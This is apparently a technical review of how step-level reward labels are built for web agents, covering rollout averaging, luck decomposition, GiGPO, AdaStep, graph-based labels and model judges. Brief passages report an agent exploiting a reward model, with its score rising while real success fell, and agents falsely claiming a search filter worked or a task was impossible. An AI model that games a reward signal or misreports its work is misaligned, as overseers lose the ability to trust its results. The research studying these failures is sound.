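A noisy average does less harm as training data for a process reward model than when a developer acts on it directly. *AgentRM* (2025), which presents methods for building reward models for agents, grows a search tree of actions on tasks such as WebShop. It estimates the value of each new state by averaging the outcomes of several simulated completions, and passes the results back up the tree. A model then learns to predict these values by minimizing squared error. Choudhury instead uses a cross-entropy loss with the averages as targets.

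Under either loss, the best prediction for a group of steps that the model can't tell apart is the mean of their labels, so errors can cancel across steps. Even if the eight rollouts for each step shared a draw, a model trained on a thousand similar steps, each labeled under different conditions, can still learn a value near 0.66. If the developer labeled all thousand during the same outage, the model will learn a value near 0.1.

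Choudhury's averages are less reliable on live sites because they combine only runs with identical histories, and a new price or advertisement is enough to make two histories different. Many groups would then contain a single run, so their labels would be 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.47 in the booking example.

The remaining errors matter because the agent learns to exploit them. Choudhury trained an agent against a reward model built from 10,000 rollouts. After 400 training steps, the agent's success rate began to fall, from 82% to 70%, while its score from the reward model kept rising. He lists too few rollouts as one cause of this kind of failure. He also trained several reward models on different parts of the data, hoping they would disagree when the agent began to exploit them, but all their scores rose together.

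### When one success is enough

Many developers turn the average into a yes-or-no label, often "yes" if at least one run succeeds. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) calls this rule "hard estimation" and the plain average "soft estimation".

*AgentPro* (Deng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses the hard rule to train agents. It stops simulating paths from a step once one succeeds, which saves computation. In the paper's example from the household game ALFWorld, the agent has to examine a mug under a desk lamp, and its third step opens a drawer with a CD in it. Two of the three simulated paths from there still complete the task, so the step counts as good. The label shows that the agent could still succeed after opening the drawer, which would be true of many useless steps.

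If a single continuation succeeds with probability $r$, and $N$ continuations are independent, the chance of a good label is

$$\Pr(\text{good}) = 1-(1-r)^N$$

as Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, write it. Suppose the agent reserves a room without free cancellation, and the automatic check wrongly accepts such a booking one time in ten. With eight rollouts, the rule marks the action good 57% of the time.

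An average of eight rollouts is too high for some copies of this step and too low for others, but it centers on 0.1. The threshold turns this random error into a systematic one, so a reward model that learns from thousands of such labels will predict 0.57. The threshold also nearly erases the differences between better actions. An action with a success probability of 0.3 gets a good label 94% of the time, and one with 0.66 gets it more than 99.9% of the time.

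When each rollout gets a separate environment draw, actions with higher success rates are still more likely to be labeled good, because the formula rises with $r$. When rollouts share one draw, this order can reverse. Suppose one action always succeeds in 10% of environment draws and never in the others, while another succeeds 5% of the time in every draw. The first succeeds twice as often overall, but with eight rollouts in one shared draw, it gets a good label only 10% of the time, against 34% for the second. With eight separate draws, the first action gets a good label 57% of the time. Spreading rollouts over more draws makes an average more accurate, but it also gives an action that succeeds only in some draws more chances to pass the hard rule.

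A shared draw can also make a good action look bad. Eight rollouts after pressing the reserve button would all fail about 0.02% of the time with separate draws, but 8.6% of the time with one shared draw, nearly always because the server was faulty.

The hard rule, which counts a step as right if at least one continuation succeeds, has still done well in experiments outside the web. Li and colleagues studied a dataset of reasoning about images, with 565,000 solutions and sixteen continuations for each step. They trained the same model on several forms of the labels and tested how well it told right steps from wrong ones. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100, was 65.1 with the hard rule, 64.3 when a step needed at least two successes, 63.0 when it needed at least three, and 61.5 with the raw averages. The order was the same for a second model.

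Li and colleagues suggest that stricter thresholds mark hard but correct steps as wrong, and that a model trained on raw averages learns their sampling noise. They still consider good labels unreliable when they rest on very few successes. If all success rates are equally likely beforehand, a step that succeeds in one of sixteen runs has a 95% chance of a true success rate below one in four. A tenth of the data matched the full set's score of 65.5 when they chose solutions that mixed right and wrong steps and whose good steps had high averages.

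*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared hard and soft labels estimated from eight completions per step. Models trained on either kind averaged 40.2 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step, while a model trained on a smaller set of human labels reached 56.5. Hard labels did much better than soft labels only after the team discarded solutions where the completions and a judge model gave different locations for the error.

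These results don't transfer directly to web agents. A line in a proof is either right or wrong, and a model can easily fail after a right one, so a single success is useful evidence that the line was right. *SCAN* (2025), a method for cleaning such labels, attributes most of the noise to this weakness in the model that completes the solution. It objects that rollouts measure that model's potential to succeed, not the correctness of the step. This objection matters much less for web agents, because their step labels are supposed to measure the chance of success. But a wrong click can still lead to success because of the site or the grader, so one success is weaker evidence than it is in a proof. The experiments with images and mathematics couldn't test this because they had no changing environment.

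Cutoffs cause similar trouble when developers apply them to differences in value. *ATLaS* (2025), which trains agents only on the most important steps of expert runs, estimates values from rollouts and calls a step critical if a difference in value exceeds 0.1. In the booking example, with eight rollouts in separate draws, two labels for the same press differ by more than 0.1 in 79% of cases. Xiong and colleagues used a margin of 0.5 on ALFWorld, where the reward is either 0 or 1. With their five rollouts, that margin would reduce the 79% to 9%, but it would also miss smaller differences that are real.

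### Separating skill from luck within a run

Averaging dilutes luck but doesn't identify it. Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, try to measure it inside each run. They begin with two people who buy lottery tickets. Both chose numbers with the same expected prize, and one of them won, so the difference between their results owes nothing to their choices. To extend this to long tasks, Pan and Schölkopf treat the environment as a second player, "nature", that picks the next state after each of the agent's actions. The return $G$, which is the total reward of the run, then has three parts:

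$$G = V(s_0) + \sum_{t} \gamma^t \Big[ A(s_t,a_t) + \gamma\, B(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) \Big]$$

$$B(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) = V(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s_t,a_t\big]$$

$V(s_0)$ is the expected return at the start. The advantages $A$ are the agent's contribution, or skill, and the terms $B$ are nature's advantages, or luck. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 1$ and no reward before the end, as in the booking example, $B$ is the same quantity that caused errors in Xi and colleagues' shortcut of computing an advantage from the change in $Q$ between two steps.

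Say the agent's chance of success is 0.60 before it chooses an action. The press on the reserve button raises it to 0.66, an advantage of +0.06. If the server turns out to be healthy, the chance rises to 0.80 and the luck term is +0.14. If the server is faulty, it falls to 0.10 and the luck term is −0.56. A run that then fails on the faulty server adds up as

$$0.60 + 0.06 - 0.56 - 0.10 = 0$$

where the −0.10 covers everything after that point. The press earns +0.06 in this run, exactly as it would in a successful one.

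Each luck term compares the next state with the mean over all the next states the site could have produced after the same action, so the terms average zero. Here, $0.8 \times 0.14 - 0.2 \times 0.56 = 0$. A single run contains only one of those next states, so if its luck term is −0.56, nothing offsets it. The average is zero only if the developer keeps every run. Healthy servers are overrepresented among successful runs, so the average luck at this step is positive if only those runs are kept.

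Pan and Schölkopf estimate the three parts jointly by fitting their sum to the returns of recorded runs. They require the advantages to average zero over the agent's possible actions, and the luck terms to average zero over nature's possible responses. The second constraint depends on the probability of each response, which is usually unknown, so they train a separate model to approximate it.

The tests used MinAtar, a set of five simplified video games. In games without randomness, leaving out the luck terms made no difference. In games with randomness, an agent trained with both corrections did best, one without the luck terms did worse, and one with neither correction did worse still.

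That version assumes that the agent sees the full state, which a web agent never does. Pan and Schölkopf (2026), in *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replace the state with the history $h$ of everything the agent has observed, done and received. Luck is now the difference between what the agent expected after its action and what the next reward and observation imply:

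$$B(h_t,a_t,r_t,o_{t+1}) = r_t + \gamma V(h_{t+1}) - Q(h_t,a_t)$$

This changes when bad luck enters the calculation. If the page looks the same after the press whether or not the server is faulty, the luck term is zero at that step and turns negative later, when the payment page times out. The new term also includes random rewards, so a grader's mistake counts as luck, whereas the 2024 version treated the reward as a fixed function of state and action.

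On 47 Atari games, the resulting agent performed about as well as Rainbow DQN, an older game-playing agent, with a tenth of the data. A larger network contributed to that gain, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the luck correction. On a website, the probabilities would be hard to estimate. A fault that occurs once in a thousand runs may appear in the logs only a few times, and it is hard to tell how much luck a timeout represents without knowing how often the payment page times out.

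### Why successful runs reward gambles

Training an agent to imitate only successful runs requires no step labels, but it implicitly treats every action in those runs as good. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows how this goes wrong when outcomes are random. The paper studies methods such as Decision Transformer, which train a model to predict the action that accompanied a given final reward, then prompt it for actions that go with a high reward.

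Their example is a game with three actions. One always pays 1, and the other two are gambles that may win or lose. The recorded data contains each action equally often. Among the runs that earned exactly 1, two thirds took the safe action and one third took a gamble that pays 1 half the time but has an average payoff of −2.5. An agent that imitates these runs gambles at the same rate, and its average payoff is

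$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times (-2.5) \approx -0.17$$

The safe action would have earned 1 every time. More data doesn't help, because the selection removes every run in which the gamble failed. The model therefore learns from data in which the gamble always succeeds, even though it sometimes fails in the real environment.

The size of the damage depends on the rewards. When the final reward is 1 or 0, imitating successful runs multiplies the probability of each action by its chance of success:

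$$\pi(a \mid s, \text{success}) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)\, Q(s,a)}{V(s)}$$

Suppose a booking agent checks the cancellation terms in half its runs and succeeds in 90% of those. In the other half, it takes the first room on the list and succeeds 50% of the time. After training on successful runs, it would check the terms 64% of the time, and its overall success rate would rise from 70% to 76%. It would still take the first room in more than a third of its runs, though further rounds of training on new successful runs would reduce that share.

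The negative result in the game comes from large losses that the selection hides, and web tasks can have such losses too. An agent may get a reward of 0 for giving up without booking anything, or for paying for a room the user can't cancel. Averaging over rollouts also treats these two failures as equal, unless the developer gives the second a lower reward.

Paster and colleagues propose a remedy, ESPER, that asks the agent for a high *expected* reward. First, a model sorts the recorded runs into clusters. It learns to choose clusters that help to predict the agent's actions but don't help a second model to predict how the environment will respond. A cluster of "gambles" would meet this requirement, but a cluster of "gambles that won" would not, because membership reveals the outcome. Second, ESPER replaces each run's reward with an average for its cluster. Third, the agent learns to act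 from these averages. In the hotel booking example, ESPER would ideally put runs that checked the terms in one cluster, labeled 0.9, and runs that took the first room in another, labeled 0.5.

This serves the same purpose for recorded runs as rollouts do for a single step, but doesn't require restarting the task. In the gambling game, ESPER earned the full 1.0, while Decision Transformer earned −0.02. In a simplified version of the tile puzzle 2048, where new tiles appear at random, ESPER averaged 0.81 and Decision Transformer 0.57, out of a possible 1. Conservative Q-Learning, an established method that estimates $Q$ from recorded data, also earned 1.0 on the gambling game and reached 0.70 on the puzzle. The failure therefore comes from selecting or conditioning on lucky outcomes, not from recorded data in itself.

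Other researchers found an error in the original theory behind ESPER, and Paster and colleagues corrected it. The guarantee now requires an agent that remembers the whole run, and clusters that contain no information about the next state beyond what is in that history. Paster and colleagues also warn that the clustering is sensitive to training settings and may fail where no model can learn to predict the environment reasonably well. Live websites may be too hard to predict, since a model would have to predict stock levels and server faults that the page doesn't show.

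## Labels from comparing runs that reach the same-looking page

GiGPO (Group-in-Group Policy Optimization), the method of Feng and colleagues, needs no extra rollouts, because it compares steps that the agent took on an identical page in eight runs of the same task. If $G$ is the group of these steps, the action at step $t$ of run $i$ gets the label

$$A^S\big(a_t^{(i)}\big) = \frac{R_t^{(i)} - \text{mean}(G)}{F}, \qquad R_t^{(i)} = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{k-t}\, r_k^{(i)}$$

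Here $R_t^{(i)}$ is the return from that step onward, mean$(G)$ is the average return in the group, and $F$ is either the standard deviation of those returns or 1. GiGPO adds this label to a score for the whole run, which compares the run's total reward with the total rewards of the other seven runs. The extra computation takes about half a second of a six-minute training iteration. On WebShop, a 7-billion-parameter model succeeded 66.1% of the time after training on whole-run scores alone and 75.2% with the step labels added.

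The group average estimates $V$, the value of the state, and a single return estimates $Q$, the value of the action. This works if all the steps in the group started from the same state and each return is typical of its action, but neither condition is guaranteed on a changing website.

### One page, two states

Suppose two runs reach an identical checkout page, but only the first has a delivery address saved in the account. The agent presses "Place order" in both. The first order goes through and the second fails, so the returns are 1 and 0. Subtracting their average of 0.5 gives the same click on the same page a label of +0.5 in the first run and −0.5 in the second.

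The correct label depends on how the address came to be saved. If the agent saved it earlier in one run and skipped that step in the other, the skipped step caused the failure, and the agent's history contains the difference. If the site happened to assign the runs different accounts, the agent couldn't tell which kind it had, and the click's value is the average over both kinds. More runs would average out the labeling error in the second case, but not always in the first.

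To see why, suppose the agent remembers what it did and acts correctly on that memory. In four of the eight runs, it has saved an address, so it presses "Place order" and finishes. In the other four, it presses "Add address", takes four more steps and also finishes. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the returns are 1 and $0.95^4 \approx 0.81$, and their average is 0.91. "Add address" gets −0.09 every time, although no other button would have worked in those runs. If $F$ is the standard deviation, the label becomes −1. More runs would give the same result, because the group compares actions taken in different states.

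*The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) shows such hidden state in real Android apps. Its benchmark, StateAliasBench, contains 800 pairs of runs in which the screen and the next action are identical but the outcomes differ. In some pairs, the agent presses "paste" with different text on the clipboard. Other pairs differ in a file's location, the order of a list or the time left on a timer.

The paper tests two world models, which predict the next screen after an action. Given only the screen and the action, a model has to make the same prediction for both members of a pair, and neither model got any pair right. Adding the full history of the run helped one of them, Code2World-8B, which then got 51% of the clipboard pairs right but at most 2% of the other kinds. Given the correct hidden state, it got 84% to 100% right. So including the history in a model's input doesn't ensure that the model will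 find the relevant fact. The pairs were built to expose this problem, so they don't show how often it occurs in ordinary use.

GiGPO would put both members of each pair in the same group. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that matching by observation can combine steps with different histories. A variant called HGPO therefore also uses the preceding steps to form groups. This separates more of the states that only look alike, but requiring steps to have more in common leaves fewer matches.

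### One state, many pages

Live sites also cause the opposite problem, because exact matching treats two pages as different if a single character has changed. Suppose the checkout page shows one of 20 adverts at random, and each of eight runs reaches it once. The chance that a given run gets the same advert as at least one other run is $1-(19/20)^7 \approx 0.30$, so on average about 70% of the steps would each form a group of one. With a clock that shows seconds, nearly all of them would.

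*Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (2026) points out that in a group of one, the return equals the average, so the label is zero whatever the agent did. That leaves only the whole-run score, which penalizes every action in a failed run equally. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this limit and describe relying on the whole-run score as a safe fallback, since training is then no worse than without step labels.

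The share of groups with only one member varies widely. In ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, fewer than 35% of GiGPO's groups had one member. *KnowGPO* (2026) measured the same kind of grouping for agents that answer questions by searching, and found that 79.4% of groups had one member and only 51.8% of steps had another step to compare with.

Looser matching gives larger groups. *KnowGPO* groups steps by what the agent has found out so far, and *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* replaces the boundaries between groups with weights based on how similar two states are. But a similarity measure that ignores a new advert may also ignore the words "sold out", which brings back the first problem, in which different states share a group.

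Another option is to let the agent describe its situation. In *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), an agent that calls tools writes a short record before every action. The method groups steps by the kind of service, the pending action, which of the user's requirements are known, and whether the last tool call returned results, returned nothing, failed or made a booking. A group needs steps from at least three of the eight runs.

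This clearly helps when tools are unreliable. If a booking call has just failed, the method compares the agent's next action with what other runs did after a failed call, so the failure doesn't count against that action. The paper notes that a record can be wrong and still group comparable steps, as long as the agent makes the same mistake each time. But a consistent mistake is a problem when it concerns hidden state. If the agent never checked whether the account had an address, it writes the same record in both checkout runs, and the two clicks still get opposite labels.

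### The same click scored 3.33 and −1.51

Even when steps are grouped correctly, each label still depends on how one run happened to end. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from GiGPO's training data. The first is a WebShop task to buy meat snacks in a particular flavor and pack size. Two runs reach the same product page and click the right flavor. One buys the product after 8 steps, while the other returns to the search results, browses further and buys it after 23. With $\gamma = 0.95$, 15 extra steps reduce a return by more than half.

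In the second example, from ALFWorld, the agent has to put a cooled pot on a stove. Four times it washes the pot in the sink, which doesn't cool it. One of these runs succeeds anyway because of what the agent does later.

| Action | What happened afterwards | GiGPO's score | AdaStep's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click the right flavor | Bought after 8 steps | 3.33 | 1.07 |
| Click the right flavor | Bought after 23 steps | −1.51 | 0.35 |
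| Wash the pot | Task succeeded | 4.13 | 0.86 |
| Wash the pot | Task failed (three runs) | −0.74 each | −0.56 each |

These scores include the whole-run part, and a success in these experiments earns a reward of 10 rather than 1. GiGPO's score for the useless washing averages +0.48 over the four runs, so training would encourage it. AdaStep's score averages −0.21.

Both errors come from the agent's later choices, since the shop and the kitchen behaved as expected. A live site could produce the same numbers. If the product page had timed out and sent the agent back to the search results, a long detour would also have followed the correct click. You couldn't tell from the return or the label whether the agent or the site had caused the detour.

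AdaStep multiplies all the step labels in a group by a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. To derive it, Wang and colleagues take the label without division by the standard deviation, $A^S = R - \text{mean}(G)$, and look for the weight that brings it closest to the true advantage $A^* = Q - V$ on average:

$$w^* = \arg\min_w\, \mathbb{E}\big[(wA^S - A^*)^2\big] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[A^S A^*]}{\mathbb{E}[(A^S)^2]}$$

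The second expression follows from setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero. It still contains the unknown $A^*$. If the $N$ steps in the group are independent samples from the same state, the numerator equals $\frac{N-1}{N}\text{Var}_a[Q(s,a)]$ and the denominator equals $\frac{N-1}{N}\text{Var}(R \mid s)$. The fractions cancel:

$$w^*(s) = \frac{\text{Var}_a[Q(s,a)]}{\text{Var}(R \mid s)} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_a[\text{Var}(R \mid s,a)]}{\text{Var}(R \mid s)}$$

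The weight is the share of the variance in returns that the choice of action explains. The last form requires only recorded returns. A developer computes the variance of the returns within each action, averages it over the actions, divides by the variance of the whole group, and subtracts the result from one.

The earlier booking agent checks the cancellation terms in half its runs. It succeeds 90% of the time when it checks and 50% of the time when it doesn't. The variance of $Q$ is 0.04 and the variance of the return is $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$, so the weight is 0.19. A check in a failed run gets $0.19 \times (0-0.7) = -0.13$ instead of −0.7. This label is less harmful but still has the wrong sign, because the weight scales every label in the group without changing its sign. In the snack example, the sign changed only because a positive whole-run score outweighed the reduced step label.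 Working back from the four numbers gives a weight of about 0.15 and a whole-run score of about 0.67.

The formula counts both chance in the environment and chance in the agent's later choices as variation within an action. This helps with some hidden state. When "Place order" succeeds with a saved address and fails without one, the returns for that click vary, and the weight falls. But in the runs where the agent remembered whether it had saved the address, each button always led to the same return. The choice of button then explains all the variance, so the weight is 1 and the wrong label for "Add address" keeps its full strength. An outage that affects every run in a group equally doesn't lower the weight either, because it causes no variation between them.

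The weight is also less reliable in small groups. AdaStep estimates it only if the group contains at least two different actions and at least two returns for each. In the smallest such group, with four returns, the estimate averages one third even if the actions make no difference, because two random pairs of returns rarely have equal averages. If a group has too few actions or returns for an estimate but its returns differ, AdaStep sets the weight to 1. Wang and colleagues tested this default on WebShop, where it gave 82.4% success, compared with 80.1% for a weight of 0. On a live site, most groups might be too small to estimate the weight, and AdaStep would then behave much like GiGPO.

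In the published tests, AdaStep raised the success rate of a 7-billion-parameter model from 77.6% to 82.4% on WebShop and from 92.7% to 97.7% on ALFWorld, averaged over three training runs. Other gains were too small to be meaningful, such as 0.7 points on WebShop for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. In the same experiments, HGPO, the variant that considers earlier steps, scored slightly above GiGPO on WebShop with the 7-billion-parameter model, at 78.5%, but below it with a 4-billion-parameter model, at 76.4% against 78.3%.

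Wang and colleagues also checked the labels directly on 3,666 groups from WebShop. They estimated the weight from half of the returns and compared the weighted labels with the average result of each action in the other half. The mean squared error was 34% lower than GiGPO's. This is better evidence about label noise than success rates are, although the returns in the two halves may come from the same runs. All the results, including those from the third benchmark, ScienceWorld, come from text worlds and a simulated shop in which identical states recur exactly. Wang and colleagues leave open how to form suitable groups when states do not recur exactly.

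### Joining the runs into a graph

Yao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Definition*, avoid judging an action by the end of its own run. Their method, GRAFT, merges all runs of a task into one graph, with a node for each state and an arrow for each action. The final nodes get the reward of the run, 1 or 0. The method then works backwards and gives each earlier node $u$ the value

$$V(u) = \gamma \sum_a \hat\pi(a \mid u) \sum_v \hat P(v \mid u,a)\, V(v)$$

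where $\hat\pi$ is how often the agent took action $a$ at $u$, and $\hat P$ is how often that action led to node $v$. It repeats the calculation until the values stop changing, since runs can loop. The basic label for a step from $s$ to $s'$ is the change in value, $\gamma V(s') - V(s)$.

If both clicks on the snack flavor lead to the same next page, they now get the same label, however long each run took afterwards. The values also draw on more runs. Under GiGPO, up to 60% of steps relied on the outcome of only one run, compared with 20% in the graph. The full GRAFT method reached 82.8% on WebShop with the same model for which Feng and colleagues reported 75.2%. The graph explains only part of this gain, because GRAFT also standardizes the labels within each node. Without that standardization, a smaller model's success fell from 80.7% to 72.9%.

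Yao and colleagues prove that their label has no error when the values are exact. The proof assumes a deterministic environment, where each action in a given state leads to only one next state $s'$. There is no reward before the task ends, so $Q(s,a) = \gamma V(s')$, and subtracting $V(s)$ gives the true advantage. Their second proof, which covers a limited number of runs, makes the same assumption.

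On a random site, the label uses only the page that happened to follow, so it also includes the luck term $B$ from Pan and Schölkopf's decomposition:

$$\gamma V(s') - V(s) = A(s,a) + \gamma B(s,a,s')$$

In the earlier booking example, suppose the reserve button leads to a payment form when the server is healthy and to an error message when it is faulty. Without discounting, the label for pressing the button is $0.80 - 0.60 = +0.20$ in the first case and $0.10 - 0.60 = -0.50$ in the second, but the correct label is +0.06 in both.

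The graph label is still more accurate than GiGPO's here. Its mean squared error is 0.078, the variance of the next page's value, compared with $0.66 \times 0.34 = 0.224$ for a label based on the final result. The variance of the next state's value can never exceed that of the final return, so with exact values, the graph label is at least as accurate on a random site, but its error is no longer guaranteed to be zero. A developer could reduce the remaining error by averaging over all the next pages that followed the same action, since $\hat P$ already records them. This requires several runs that took the same action from the same node, which are rare on a live site because of small differences between pages.

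Hidden state distorts step labels more in a graph than in GiGPO's separate groups. Suppose half the runs save an address and succeed, while the other half skip it and fail, and all of them pass through the same-looking checkout page. The graph merges these pages into one node with a value of 0.5. Saving the address and skipping it both lead to that node, so they get the same label, and the step that decided the outcome gets no credit. GiGPO would score saving the address at +0.5 and skipping it at −0.5, because it keeps each run's own result.

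### Grouping by the recorded state

Merging different states and separating equal ones both result from using the page as a substitute for the state. On a site the developer controls, the software can record the state itself. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chung, Byun and colleagues, 2026) introduces WebStep, a benchmark of 1,800 tasks on ten such sites. Each site runs on an explicit model of its own state, which covers the agent's position (the address, search terms, filters and open windows) and the facts the agent has seen so far about each item. When the agent clicks, the model computes the next state and the site draws the page from it, so the record is exact and nobody has to reconstruct it from screenshots.

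Chung and colleagues use these records to find the last state shared by a successful and a failed run of the same task, then compare what the agent did next. For most of the six agents tested, the failed run usually diverged when the agent opened an item's page, which suggests that it picked the wrong item. In other pairs, the failed run continued where the successful one ended, or it ended too early.

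This comparison still relies on final outcomes. A failed run may leave the shared path with a sensible action and go wrong ten steps later, and a successful run can include washing the pot unnecessarily. The recorded states show which steps can be compared, but judging the actions would still take several runs from each state.

WebStep is a benchmark for evaluation, and Chung and colleagues did not train agents on labels from it. A developer could use its states instead of pages to form GiGPO's groups. A changed advert would then no longer split a group, and two checkout pages with different saved addresses would be in separate groups if the site's model included the address. However, WebStep's sites are deterministic and lack most of the variation that makes grouping hard on live sites, including content that updates by itself, state that depends on the session, delayed loading and personal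 recommendations.

A developer can't directly read the state of someone else's live site, so they have to infer it. *The GUI Is Not the State* trains a small model to do this from the history of the run, for the four kinds of hidden state in its benchmark. The model recovered the state exactly in 88.6% of cases, and in 79.8% in a separate test of transfer between apps. However, it was trained on examples whose true state the experimenters had read from the device, which a developer can't do with someone else's live shop.

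## Labels given by a model acting as judge

A judge model can label a step without extra rollouts or a second run that reached the same page. It can grade the step before the browser carries out the action or after the next page appears, and this timing determines how luck affects the label.

### Scoring before or after the action

Web-Shepherd scores actions before they run, as does the web agent in *WEBOPERATOR* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025). At each page, GPT-4o proposes and scores several actions, and WebOperator queues the untried ones. It can later return to an earlier page to try the next best action.

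Consider two actions on the hotel site. In the first, the agent presses the reserve button on the right room, and the booking server is healthy 80% of the time, as before. In the second, the agent takes the first room on the list without reading the cancellation terms, which works half the time. Suppose a judge estimates the chance of success perfectly from whatever it can see:

| Action | What the next page shows | Score before | Score after |
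|---|---|---|---|
| Press the reserve button | A payment form | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Press the reserve button | An error message | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| Take the first room | "Free cancellation" | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Take the first room | "Non-refundable" | 0.50 | 0.10 |

In all four rows, the score before the action is $Q(s,a)$, which is the correct label. The score after the action is $V(s')$, which correctly estimates the agent's prospects on the new page. As a label for the action, however, $V(s')$ is too low for the button click when the server is faulty and too high for the careless choice when the room happens to be suitable. A developer who stores both scores can subtract the first from the second to estimate Pan and Schölkopf's luck term for that step. With real judges, the difference would also include the errors in both scores.

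The score before the action depends on the judge's estimate of how often the site fails. Suppose the server is faulty 60% of the time today. Pressing the button is then worth only $0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.38$, but the page looks the same, so the judge still gives 0.66. If the site also has an email form that gets the room half the time regardless of the server's state, the agent should use the form today, but the judge's scores will favor the button. Still, 0.66 is the better training label if the label is meant to hold on ordinary days.

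A score can also go out of date while an action waits in WebOperator's queue. Before returning to an old page, WebOperator repeats the route in a second browser tab, compares each page with a stored copy and abandons the return if they differ. Dihan and colleagues acknowledge that on a highly dynamic site every attempt to return may fail, so the agent could only move forward.

A judge that scores an action before it is taken has to guess what the action will do. Zhang and colleagues describe two wrong guesses by their own model, WebArbiter, on GitLab. In one case, the agent could click on its to-do list or hover over it. WebArbiter preferred hovering because it seemed safer, but hovering did nothing. In the other, the agent said it wanted to set the user's status, but its click referred to the wrong element on the page. WebArbiter approved the click because the stated reason matched the task.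 A judge that saw the result of each action would have had the evidence to catch both mistakes.

WebOperator gives a rough measure of how much seeing an action's result helps in judging it, though only for the narrower question of whether the action permanently changes something. Before a click, simple rules flag actions that might do so, including most button presses. After the click, the software checks whether the browser sent the kind of request that usually changes data on the server. This check confirmed only about 37% of the flagged actions. The rules are deliberately cautious, so a judge that examined each action more closely would probably have raised fewer false alarms.

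A judge that waits for the next page before labeling a step has to work out why that page looks the way it does. Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* that time-outs and pages that fail to load can change a result regardless of what the agent decided. If an error message identifies the server as the cause, the judge can allow for it. An empty list of hotels is harder to interpret, because a broken search service and an overly narrow filter can produce the same page.

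### Errors in judging whole runs

*AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 runs by four language-model agents on five web benchmarks. Six experts marked each run as a success or a failure, and the researchers compared these verdicts with those of 12 model judges. No judge had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs that each judge accepted had failed. The judges used models from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and current models may well do better. The judges assessed whole runs, but developers often use such a verdict as the final reward from which they compute step labels.

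Lù and colleagues found four common kinds of error in a GPT-4o judge, and give an example of each:

- A user asked for the item in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second item in the first row and described it as the right one, and the judge agreed.
- An agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and then stated that it had succeeded. The judge accepted the statement.
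- An agent had to buy a box of cereal but only found the right one and added it to the cart. The judge called this a purchase.
- An agent found the travel time that the user wanted, but reported that the task was impossible instead of giving the answer. The judge overlooked this.

In the first two cases, the judge relied on the agent's own account of the page. An experiment with GPT-4o mini suggests that this account strongly influences the judge's labels. The judge's precision was 60.7% when it was given neither a screenshot nor the text outline of the final page, and 64.5% when it was given the screenshot. Relying on the agent's account is particularly risky on unreliable sites. If the site ignores a click on the reserve button, the agent may still write that it has reserved the room, and a judge that relies on this account will reward the step.

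The benchmarks' own checking programs made the opposite mistake. Their precision was 83.8%, but they marked only 55.9% of the successful runs as successful. One program required the answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that named the park correctly. Rollouts that end with such a check can give a good step a low label even on a site that never changes.

### Why a stronger judge can have the same gap

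A more capable model may stop mistaking a full cart for a purchase, but it can't recover evidence it never receives. Suppose a hotel site always shows the same "Thank you" page, but only 90% of bookings reach its database. A judge that sees only the page and the steps before it can't tell successful bookings from failed ones. At best, it can give every run a score of 0.9. If it has to answer yes or no, it will accept them all and be wrong about 10%.

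Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, makes this argument precise and tests it on a simulated customer-support desk. A scripted agent handles refund requests correctly by verifying the customer, looking up the order, reading the refund policy and checking eligibility before it pays. To create a fault, the software changes one step of a correct run and replays the edited run in a fresh copy of the desk. Each faulty run is therefore paired with a correct one, and nobody has to label either by hand. The test set contains 100 correct runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six types of fault.

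Four of the faults leave the final reply to the customer unchanged. In these runs, the agent either looks up the order again instead of the policy, requests the policy for an invented product, skips the eligibility check, or refunds the wrong amount. A 14-billion-parameter model acting as judge, given only the customer's request and the final reply, flagged 34% to 76% of these runs, depending on the fault.

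This looks like partial success, but the request and the reply are identical in the clean twin, and the judge flagged the twins just as often. Mohammadi therefore recommends measuring the difference between the two:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\hat y(\tau_i) - \hat y(\tau_i^0)\Big]$$

Here $\hat y$ is 1 if the judge flags a run and 0 otherwise, $\tau_i$ is a faulty run, and $\tau_i^0$ is its clean twin. $\Delta$ was zero for all four faults. Its expected value is zero for any judge whose verdict depends only on the request and the reply, because the judge receives the same input for both runs in a pair.

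The same model flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs when it saw every step and was told to check each one. The instructions mattered as well as the evidence. In a later experiment, the judge saw every step but was told to assess only the reply, and $\Delta$ for the four faults was 0.69, compared with 1.00 when it had to check each step.

The step-checking judge was still poor at comparing the reply with the evidence. In one of the two remaining faults, the agent adds an invented promise to its reply, such as saying it has cancelled a subscription nobody mentioned. The judge caught 9 of the 50 cases of this fault, and 8 of those 9 contained the same sentence about a voucher.

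Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. When a language model ran the desk, automatic checks found 13 faulty runs out of 60, and the step-checking judge flagged only 6 of those 13. Most of the faulty runs it missed stopped early with a reply that sounded like a solution.

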